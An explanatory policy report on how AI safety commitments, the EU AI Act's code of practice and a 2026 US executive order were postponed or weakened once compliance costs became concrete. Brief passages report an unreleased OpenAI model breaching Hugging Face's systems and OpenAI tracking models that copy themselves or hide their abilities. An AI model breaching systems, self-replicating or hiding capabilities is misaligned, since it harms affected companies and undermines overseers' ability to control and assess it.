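# Breakdowns of AI safety consensus when compliance costs became concrete

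## What counts as agreement, a concrete cost and a breakdown

AI safety policy consists of laws, voluntary commitments and official tests that aim to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. Since 2023, much of it in the European Union and the United States has followed a similar pattern. Companies, legislators and voters endorse a measure while it is still general, but some of them stop supporting it once it includes a deadline, a size threshold, a duty to disclose or a fine. For example, a company declines to sign, a parliament moves the date, or a president sends the text back. This does not happen every time. In some cases that look similar, the people resisting had never agreed to the measure, so no agreement broke down. Telling these cases apart requires fairly exact definitions.

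### The same rule as a principle and as a number

The rule "test dangerous models before release" is very popular. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a poll of 1,690 US adults, found that 89% favoured independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment and 80% would let the federal government block a risky one. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters from the same month, 71% backed mandatory safety testing before release and 13% opposed it. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% depending on the wording. Some pollsters have also mentioned a possible downside. Gallup found that 80% of adults favoured keeping rules on AI safety and data security even if AI then develops more slowly. But "more slowly" is vague, and neither Verasight nor the AI Policy Institute reports a question about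 how many days a developer should wait.

In May 2026, the White House drafted an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. The draft, which Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed in full, invited developers to give the government access to certain advanced models "for a period of up to 90 days" before releasing them to other trusted partners. Gold and Holmes reported in CNN's *White House Postpones Executive Order On A.I* that some of the companies preferred a shorter period, such as 14 days. President Trump called off the signing on 21 May, then signed a version that shortened the period to 30 days on 2 June.

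*Nominal support* is a documented endorsement of a measure, or of its aim, before anyone has set its costs and deadlines. The term does not imply insincerity, since a company can sincerely favour testing and still think 90 days is too long. A *compliance cost* is anything people or organisations give up to comply with a rule. A *breakdown* is a refusal, postponement, narrowing or weakening of a measure that follows nominal support once a cost becomes specific. By that definition, the cut from 90 days to 30 was a mild breakdown.

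The fourth term, *robust policy*, means a policy that people with very different estimates of AI risk all judge worthwhile. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, predicts that AI will transform the world within about a decade. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts something closer to the gradual spread of electricity. In a joint essay, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the two groups still call many actions "sensible in any possible future world". Both want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to evaluate models regularly, and governments to build up technical staff. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) uses "robust" similarly, for jobs policy that holds up across the futures that rival camps predict.

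The joint essay doesn't specify how strict the rules should be. It gives no number of days, no fine, and no model size at which the duties begin. Its agreement is therefore nominal support, and doesn't establish whether both camps would accept the same burden for an audit. Someone who thinks catastrophe very unlikely has less reason to accept a 90-day wait than someone who thinks it likely.

### Five questions for each case

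The same five questions apply to every case:

1. Who had endorsed what beforehand?
2. Which cost became specific?
3. Who then resisted?
4. What changed in the text or the timetable?
5. What survived?

The first matters most, because opposition that was always there is not a breakdown. A source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) said of the May draft that Trump "just hates regulation" and that David Sacks, his AI adviser, "hated" the order. If that is right, neither man withdrew support, because neither had given any. The companies, however, did show earlier support before resisting a specific cost. Axios described them as broadly supportive of model testing, and the leading ones already submitted models for voluntary tests at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office. But according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed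 the AI Executive Order*, AI companies, along with Sacks, warned that 90 days would be too burdensome.

However, these reports rest on unnamed sources, and none of them identifies the companies that wanted fewer days, so the firm that praised testing may not have been the one that complained about the 90 days. Showing that a particular company changed its position requires that company's own statements from before and after.

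The party that endorses a rule and the party that resists it can also be different. A legislature may pass a law over an industry's objections and later postpone it under pressure from the same industry. Only the legislature's support has then broken down, because the industry opposed the law from the start. Polls can show that a principle is popular, but voters don't set release schedules or draft the text, so their support can stay at 80% while the rule gets narrower.

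Answering the fourth question requires comparing the May draft with the signed June text. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported that Sacks had pushed for a sentence ruling out mandatory government licensing and had secured a voluntary scheme limited to advanced models. Both were already in the May draft, the licensing sentence word for word. Anything Sacks won on those points he must have won before that draft, so they do not count as changes between May and June. The number of days did change, from 90 in the draft to "up to 30 days" in the signed text, as quoted in IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. WIRED found few other substantive changes.

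The voluntary access scheme survived the dispute on paper, but it is hard to see in operation. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that in August the White House said it had completed the framework on time but would not say what was in it or when companies would start using it.

### What a rule can cost

The most ordinary costs are money and staff. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can meet their legal duties, has many examples. Signatories keep documentation on each model for at least ten years and give enough outside evaluators free access to their most advanced versions, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

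Delay counts as a compliance cost even when the developer pays nothing for the testing. Gold reported in *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models* that many companies wanted a shorter review because models develop so quickly. A fixed wait takes up a larger share of a model's useful life when its successor is only months away.

Compliance can also require developers to disclose secrets. EU law obliges them to document a model's architecture, training process and data for the regulator, and to publish a summary of the training content. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the regulator can also request source code. Developers face legal exposure too. The AI Office, the European Commission's unit for these rules, can fine a developer that breaks them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is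 higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum above 9 billion euros. Legal exposure can also lie in the future. Gizmodo, citing Politico, reports that Sacks warned Trump that a voluntary review might one day become mandatory.

Loss to rivals is the hardest cost to check. Trump said of the May draft that "we're leading China" and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. A law states the fine for breaking it, but the size of a competitive loss depends on how far ahead a company or country is, what its rivals do while it waits, and whether the same rule binds them. People may cite such a loss sincerely, or because it sounds more respectable than another cost that is their real concern, and you can't tell which from the text of the rule.

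A law may impose a cost some time before that cost becomes specific. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", which gives a company very little to plan with. The code of practice turned that phrase into deadlines, including two days for incidents affecting critical infrastructure. With a two-day deadline, a company can work out how many people it needs on call at weekends.

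### How a rule gives way

Rules usually break down in one of four ways. One is *refusal*, where someone declines to join and the text stays the same. Christoph names Meta as the most prominent developer that did not sign the EU code. Outright refusal is mostly limited to voluntary measures, since a company that refuses a binding law has to break it, fight it in court or leave the market.

*Postponement* keeps a duty but delays the date it takes effect. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems by up to 16 months. The same package would also *narrow the scope* of some full duties by extending small firms' lighter requirements, such as simpler technical documentation, to another 8,250 mid-sized companies. It would *weaken a duty* by replacing companies' general obligation to train their staff in AI with a request that the Commission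 and national governments encourage such training.

None of this proves bad faith. The Commission said it was postponing because the technical standards companies needed to comply were late, which is at least partly true. The four labels record only that a rule was relaxed and how far. Why rules are relaxed is a question for theories of implementation, which explain what happens to a law as it is put into practice.

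### The two tracks of the EU AI Act

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It treats AI models and AI systems separately, so delaying the rules for one does not delay the rules for the other. A model becomes a system once someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. For example, a program that uses a large language model to rank job applicants is a system.

The duties for AI systems depend on how the system is used. The Act bans some uses, such as social scoring. The next tier is high-risk systems, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples such as CV-sorting software, credit scoring, exam scoring and AI components in robot-assisted surgery. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must set up risk management, logging, data checks and human oversight, and must register the system in an EU database. Chatbots and deepfakes are subject to transparency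 duties. The Act places no obligations on other systems, which the Commission estimated to be 85% of the total when it prepared the law.

For general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and go into many products, the duties apply to the model whatever people later use it for. Under the rough test in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model is general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text, and its *training compute* exceeded 10^23 FLOP (arithmetic operations). Developers of these models must document them, inform the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish the summary of training content. Above 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes "systemic risk" and adds further duties. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model (including by deliberate attack), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents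 and guard the model against theft. The developer may argue that its model does not belong in this class, and the Commission decides. Following the code of practice is one way to demonstrate compliance, but a developer can choose another and defend it.

The original dates come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* as it stood before a 2026 amendment. The date for older models comes from the *General FAQ*.

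| Original date | General-purpose models | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | | Bans on prohibited uses |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for newly released models | |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement begins, including fines | Duties for high-risk uses in listed areas, such as hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for models released before 2 August 2025 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices |

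The amendment moved the starting date for the listed high-risk uses to 2 December 2027 (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*) but did not change the date for general-purpose models.

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, which reproduces the original wording, excludes the power to fine model developers from the August 2025 start. For a year, developers had duties but could not be fined. The AI Office also promised to treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Support that a company voiced during that year is therefore weaker evidence of agreement than support that lasts beyond August 2026.

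### State and federal rules in the United States

The United States has no counterpart to the AI Act. Congress has passed no general law on frontier models (the most capable models of their time), and some states have passed their own laws. California and New York have legislated on the largest developers, and Colorado on high-risk uses. A federal statute can override state law (preemption). An executive order is weaker because it directs federal agencies, does not by itself repeal state law, and can be revoked by any president. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security* reports that in January 2025 Trump revoked President Biden's October 2023 order, which had imposed testing and reporting requirements on AI developers.

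Trump has also sought to keep state regulation to a minimum, as Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) notes, and in December 2025 he signed an order aimed at state AI rules that his administration considered too burdensome. Meanwhile, according to Gizmodo, OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying for the state laws they preferred. A developer can thus face a binding state requirement and a voluntary federal request on the same subject, and its support for one is weak evidence of its position on the other. When a company calls for a single federal standard, it may want strong rules everywhere or relief from the states' rules. To tell which, one has to know what the federal standard would contain and which state laws it would displace.

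In the AI Policy Institute's survey of voters, 50% would let states regulate AI until Congress passes a law, 20% would let them set their own rules indefinitely, and 16% would bar them from doing so. The most popular answer is about as vague as "test before release", since it doesn't specify how much a federal law would have to require before it replaced state laws.

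## Company safety promises of 2023 and 2024 and what was delivered

The leading AI developers made public safety promises before any law on frontier models bound them. These promises show what each company supported while the cost of compliance was still unclear, so anyone can compare them with what the company did later.

### What the companies signed

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. Eight more firms, including Nvidia and IBM, signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Elon Musk's xAI is not among the 16. The commitments included testing systems before release, protecting model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft, and reporting publicly what the systems can and cannot do. *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023),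 as held in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has no deadlines. Only the promise of public reports obliged the companies to publish anything.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, were more exact. Sixteen companies signed initially, this time including both Meta and xAI. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each signatory would publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, which opened in France on 10 February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and explain what the company would do if it reached one. Signatories also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

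As written, that promise looks expensive to keep, and it has no exception for a company whose rivals are less careful. But each company sets its own thresholds. Another clause lets a company's approach "evolve" as long as it explains the change publicly, so a signatory that rewrites its framework has not necessarily broken the promise.

Meta signed both sets of promises and later refused to sign the EU code of practice.

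### How much they delivered

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the eight White House commitments, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety work, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other companies.

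| White House commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Sharing information on risks | 53% |
| Testing by deliberate attack | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

The paper gives two averages for the weakest category, 17% in the abstract and 23% in the results. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which has a zero in one part of the paper and full marks in another. The top score is also inflated, because companies that make no audio or images passed the content-marking questions by default. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%.

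Companies generally did best on the commitments that were easiest to keep. All 16 companies published what their models can do, which also helps market them. Five published safety evaluations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic were credited with sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models.

However, a zero means only that the researchers found no public proof, and a company may have kept a promise without publishing the evidence. This matters most for model weights, since describing defences in detail helps attackers. The scoring could also be generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse. The promises were vague enough that the two scorers initially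 disagreed on about a quarter of the answers. It is also unclear from the scores what companies would have done without the promises, because nobody measured their conduct beforehand.

The Seoul promise is easier to check because the companies promised to publish a document. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the signatories nine days after the deadline. It found that ten of the 16, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly met every part of the promise. Six got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. The group judged quality as well as punctuality, and it called even OpenAI's and Microsoft's risk thresholds vague.

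METR, a research group that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, lists the twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Ten of them, including Meta and xAI, were original Seoul signatories. The other six signatories, IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, were missing from the list ten months after the deadline. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Cohere's framework had neither, although Cohere had signed the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model it could not make safe enough.

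### Late reports and late access

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document describing how a developer tested a model. Within days it had offered the model to all of its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions. According to TIME, Google's head of product for Gemini said on 3 April that the release was "experimental" and that Google had already run safety tests and would publish a card at the production launch. Google published a short card 22 days after the release and the details of specific safety evaluations on 28 April.

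That August, 60 UK parliamentarians signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust". According to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, they demanded that Google count a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish safety reports on a set timeline, and name the outside testers and government agencies involved. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had checked the model. It also told TIME that the institute had received the model only after release.

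I would separate the two complaints, because they aren't equally strong.

The Seoul text sets no deadline for reporting on an individual model, so whether the report was late depends on what counts as "deployment". PauseAI said only that the late report violated the "spirit" of one commitment. The complaint about government testers is stronger, because signatories had promised to explain how governments take part in assessing their models, and Google had not answered reporters who asked.

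Four developers agreed at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 to let the UK AI Safety Institute test their systems before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of the four had not yet done so by late April 2024.

OpenAI's disputes were about which products need a safety report. It published none for GPT-4.1, saying the model was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models beat it on many benchmarks. In February 2025 it released Deep Research, a tool that carries out long online research tasks, and published the safety report 22 days later. OpenAI said it had tested the tool rigorously before release. In April, it promised to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release" and cited Deep Research as an example. Under that wording, OpenAI can decide which models count as frontier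 and how late a report can be.

### How companies rewrote their frameworks

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. OpenAI would not release a model with "High" capability in one of these areas until it had sufficiently reduced the risk. Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* reports that OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without similar protections, though it promised to be cautious about doing so. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, whose previous limit had been "medium risk", would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

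According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), OpenAI also added categories for models that could copy themselves or hide their abilities, but it stopped specifically evaluating persuasion, where its recent models had already reached "medium" risk.

By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework again. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had determined that an upcoming system, Astra, might have reached the critical threshold for cybersecurity, and that another of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

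Anthropic's record is more detailed because its Responsible Scaling Policy includes a log of changes. The original policy of September 2023 required Anthropic to have stricter safeguards in place if a model reached a given level of capability. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic as saying that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" when safety work falls behind. The policy allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless bad actor being close to causing a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception to cover any developer about to pass one of the capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

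The log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also records smaller adjustments. In October 2024 the company lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had favoured frequent tests over thorough ones. In May 2025, the month it first put its "ASL-3" safeguards into effect, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protection against model theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said that so few employees could steal a model that they barely changed the risk. That may be right, but the timing fits the pattern of narrowing a standard as it takes effect.

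Version 3.0, of February 2026, dropped the implied promise to pause. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it moved protection against theft by the most capable states into the recommendations. It still commits to delay in two situations, both involving models able to automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams:

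- Anthropic has a clear lead. It will then delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses the lead.
- All competitors with such models have strong safety measures. It will then delay until its own are at least as good.

This does not cover a close race against a competitor with weak safeguards, the situation where a pause would hurt Anthropic the most. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. Both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some work later in 2026.

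### Learning or retreat

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their promises to pause unilaterally. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, had seven experts grade nine companies, and the best overall grade was Anthropic's C+. The index too relied mainly on public evidence, and only five of the nine companies answered its survey. It also grades companies on more than whether they keep their promises. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence for now.

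The argument that companies learned from experience is that their old promises turned out to be badly designed. Anthropic (2026) says it could not tell clearly when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not make a strong claim that they were safe, but the results didn't show that they were dangerous either. Longer laboratory trials took so much time that more powerful models were out before the trials ended. Anthropic also cites a RAND report that calls the highest level of security "currently not possible". A company also has a reason not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold if doing so triggers an expensive pause.

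Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research centre, accept much of this in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They disliked the revision at first but warmed to it. Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place, and it added regular reports on the overall risk from its models, including some models it uses only internally. Williams and Freund think it is better for the company to admit a constraint than to leave a promise in its policy that it wouldn't follow.

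The argument that Anthropic retreated starts with the company's own explanation, which, Firstpost reports, cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. A promise to pause matters only when pausing is expensive, so dropping it because rivals are moving fast removes it when it would have had an effect. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Williams and Freund point out that the escape clause always made the pause conditional, but that Anthropic let people believe it was binding. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the extra reporting, most of which still depends on Anthropic's account of itself.

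Much of this disagreement is about whether a pause by one company would make anyone safer. Anthropic argues that it would let the least careful developers take the lead. Williams and Freund acknowledge the strength of that argument, but they also think a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have pushed governments to act. Nobody has tested either claim at the scale the old policy envisaged. Anthropic already had rivals in 2023, and it says it had hoped governments would be ready to help by the time the demanding thresholds were close.

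The vaguer thresholds and slower evaluations seem to be at least partly the result of learning, because Anthropic can point to specific tests that didn't settle the question. Dropping the pause is a breakdown in this report's sense, even if the reasons were sincere, because Anthropic had endorsed the aim and then weakened the commitment as its models improved and the cost became clearer. It did this before facing the race it fears, which it says "has not yet arisen".

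The published frameworks have outlasted the promise to pause, partly because legislators began to require them. California now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. In May 2026, OpenAI issued a separate document explaining how its practices align with California's law and the EU code (OpenAI, 2026), and Anthropic has a similar one. Both companies also keep their voluntary policies, which they can still rewrite.

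## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI and the refusals to sign

Companies wrote their own safety frameworks, as they had promised at Seoul, but no regulator could enforce them. The EU's AI Act made much of the same work a legal duty, and a code of practice published in July 2025 describes how to carry it out. Most large developers signed the code, but Meta refused.

### What a signature changes

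The Act's duties for developers of systemic-risk models are binding but brief, and they mostly leave open how to comply. The code supplies a method, and its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts prepared the code as a voluntary tool, and the safety and security chapter is relevant only to the small number of developers with systemic-risk models.

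A company that signs the code has the same legal duties but can show that it meets them by following the code. The European Commission then focuses on checking whether the company follows it. Signatories can withdraw at any time. A company that doesn't sign has to report its own measures and explain why they are enough, for instance with a "gap analysis" that compares them with the code. It may also get more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how the company works.

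So no company could escape the duties by refusing to sign. A company may dislike much of the code and still sign it as the cheaper way to comply, so a signature is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks.

### Nine months of drafting and a request for delay

Work on the code began on 30 September 2024 with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 participants from industry, civil society and academia, according to Agence Europe's *EU AI Office launches work on its code of practice*. *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a briefing for the European Parliament by Marcelin and Apraxine (2025), gives a figure of nearly 1,400 for the first round of drafting. The first draft came out in November 2024 and two more followed. The Act required the code to be ready by 2 May 2025, but the experts did not publish the fourth and final version until 10 July, about three weeks before the duties for new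 models began.

None of the first three drafts satisfied the participants. Reactions to the final version were mixed and suggest that it had moved at least some way towards what developers wanted. Kent Walker, Alphabet's president of global affairs, wrote that it "comes closer to supporting Europe's innovation and economic goals". Other technology companies also saw improvements, though some still complained that the code went beyond the Act. Civil society groups acknowledged improvements but remained dissatisfied.

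Several provisions in the final safety chapter lighten the load on developers:

- A company can deliver its report on a new model up to 15 business days late if the AI Office thinks it is acting in good faith and it has sent an interim report.
- It can skip some outside testing for a model that is no more dangerous than one already assessed.
- It has to publish summaries of its safety documents only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.
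- The security measures don't apply to a model that is less capable than one anybody can download.

While the experts were finishing the text, chief executives of European companies asked the Commission in an open letter to delay the Act by two years, arguing that companies needed more time to comply. Marcelin and Apraxine report that the Commission said the legal deadlines would stand but the date for applying the code was open to discussion. It suggested the end of 2025 for the code.

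The companies had a point about timing, since the detailed guidance came ten weeks late and left them little time to use it. But a two-year postponement would have given them far more time than they had lost. They also already had a year without fines, and the Commission gave cybersecurity as an example of work covered by its good-faith promise to signatories. The Commission therefore kept the deadline but softened its practical effect during the first year. Only the rules for high-risk systems were later formally postponed.

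### What the safety chapter requires

The chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, contains ten commitments. They follow a model from development to use.

The developer first writes a *framework*, a document describing how it will manage the risks. It must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that its model has not yet reached, and estimate when a future model will reach that level. It must approve the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model, and no later than four weeks after telling the Commission that it has a systemic-risk model. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy.

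Next comes the risk assessment. Every signatory has to consider four dangers:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

The developer also looks for other systemic risks. For each risk, it tests the model, works out how harm could occur, and estimates the probability and severity. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a margin for error. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must reduce it before going ahead and, if necessary, withhold, restrict or recall the model.

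As with the Seoul promise, each company sets its own threshold for unacceptable risk, but under the code it has to justify that threshold to a regulator that can fine it.

Outside evaluation is one of the more intrusive parts of the code. A developer that used no independent evaluators before release must explain which of two exceptions applied. After release, developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, to the reasoning the model writes out as it works, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules, and they normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

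On security, the developer must protect the model against insiders and against outside groups roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to 1 million euros to spend. Anthropic, which signed the code, had dropped sophisticated insiders from one of its own security standards in May 2025, so the code may require more of the company than its own policy did. On management, one arrangement the chapter accepts is to have a senior executive who monitors risk and is not responsible for research or products.

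The developer must give the AI Office a *model report* by the day it releases the model. An extension can delay the report until about three weeks after release at most, roughly as long as Google took to publish its short model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The report explains why the risks are acceptable and includes the test results, with at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The developer generally has to update the report every six months for its most capable models.

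The last main duty is to report serious incidents. The reporting period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved or reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm.

| What the model led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
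| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The developer then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

The cost of compliance depends heavily on the company, because the chapter calls for "appropriate" effort at almost every step. Signatories recognise in its preamble that the work merits "significant investment of time and resources". If a hypothetical large developer needed 200 more specialists at 500,000 euros a year each, it would pay 100 million euros annually, or about 1% of the maximum fine for a company of Alphabet's size. The same bill would ruin a small developer, which is one reason the chapter lets smaller firms simplify some duties.

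The regulator also needs specialists. The chairs who led the drafting wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit. According to Pisonero Hernández, 40 of the office's 140 staff were working on AI safety in the months before enforcement began. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people.

### Who signed

As of September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed all three chapters. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show in another way that it complies with the transparency and copyright duties. Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek are not on the list.

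The number 21 overstates how many companies accepted the burden of the safety chapter. The chairs wrote the chapter on the assumption that only 5 to 15 developers would have systemic-risk models. Many of the other signatories are small firms that may never train one, and the chapter places no burden on those that don't. IBM and Mistral signed, although neither had published its promised Seoul framework by December 2025. The code requires a framework only for systemic-risk models and does not always require publication, so this may not be a breach. Still, signing in the first year was weak evidence that a company would do what it had promised.

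Google signed the code but warned that departures from EU copyright law, "steps that slow approvals" and requirements exposing trade secrets could harm European competitiveness. The complaints about approvals and trade secrets apply to the safety chapter. Google had concrete objections similar to some of Meta's but signed anyway. It also said it would keep working with the AI Office to make sure the code was "proportionate", which suggests that it expected to continue arguing about the details as a signatory.

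### Meta's reasons and the text of the Act

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on 18 July 2025 that Meta would not sign the code. Kroet's *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* quotes him as saying that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". His main objections were that the code created legal uncertainties, included measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", and would hold back both the development of frontier models in Europe and the European companies that build on them.

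The complaint about scope is partly right. The Act's duties for systemic-risk models cover evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity. They include no right for outsiders to test a version with few safeguards, no limit on how long a company can delay their findings, and no rule about which executive monitors risk. But as Marcelin and Apraxine explain, the Act requires the authorities to make sure that the code covers "at least" the developers' obligations, which sets a minimum and leaves room for more detail. Most of the safety chapter describes ways to do what the Act already requires. The rules on outside testers are probably the best example of an addition.

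The code is voluntary, so a company that refuses to sign is not bound by the additions, but it can't ignore them. MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025) notes that the Commission regards the code as the benchmark for compliance, and a company doing a gap analysis has to explain every measure it leaves out. Meta's objection has some force, since a voluntary document can become close to compulsory if the regulator judges everyone against it.

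Kaplan was also right that the code leaves legal questions open. It defines "state of the art" as going beyond best practice, so the standard will keep changing. More than a year after the code's publication, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) was still clarifying how to interpret one commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. It included a detailed checklist for one measure because that measure needed the most clarification.

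Uncertainty is a weak reason for refusing to sign the code, because the Act is vaguer. For example, a company that doesn't sign has no fixed deadlines for reporting incidents and has to guess what the AI Office will accept. Refusing makes more sense if Meta was worried about promising more than the law required and having the regulator check whether it kept those promises.

The third reason is a prediction about investment and innovation, which the text of the Act cannot confirm or refute. The code can delay a release, since the developer must finish its assessment first. But companies that don't sign must also assess and reduce systemic risks, so the burden of signing is only the difference between complying through the code and complying without it.

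Meta could also have signed part of the code, but MLex reports that it refused even after the Commission clarified that companies could opt out of individual chapters. If copyright had been its only objection, it could have signed just the safety chapter, as xAI did. Either Meta objected to the safety chapter as well, or it saw too little benefit in a partial signature. The safety measure of recalling a model may have particularly concerned Meta, though this is a guess about its motives. Much of its AI strategy relied on models that anyone could download, and a developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

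### Enforcement since August 2026

During the first year, the AI Office mostly talked to companies informally. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, calls that approach "very cooperative". On 2 August 2026 the office gained the power to enforce the rules by evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining their developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Just before then, OpenAI set out how its safety work matched the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). A regulation on how the Commission tests models and conducts fining proceedings took effect on 10 August (the text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*).

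The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of systemic-risk models got additional questions. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), an AFP story in The Star, describes the requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation.

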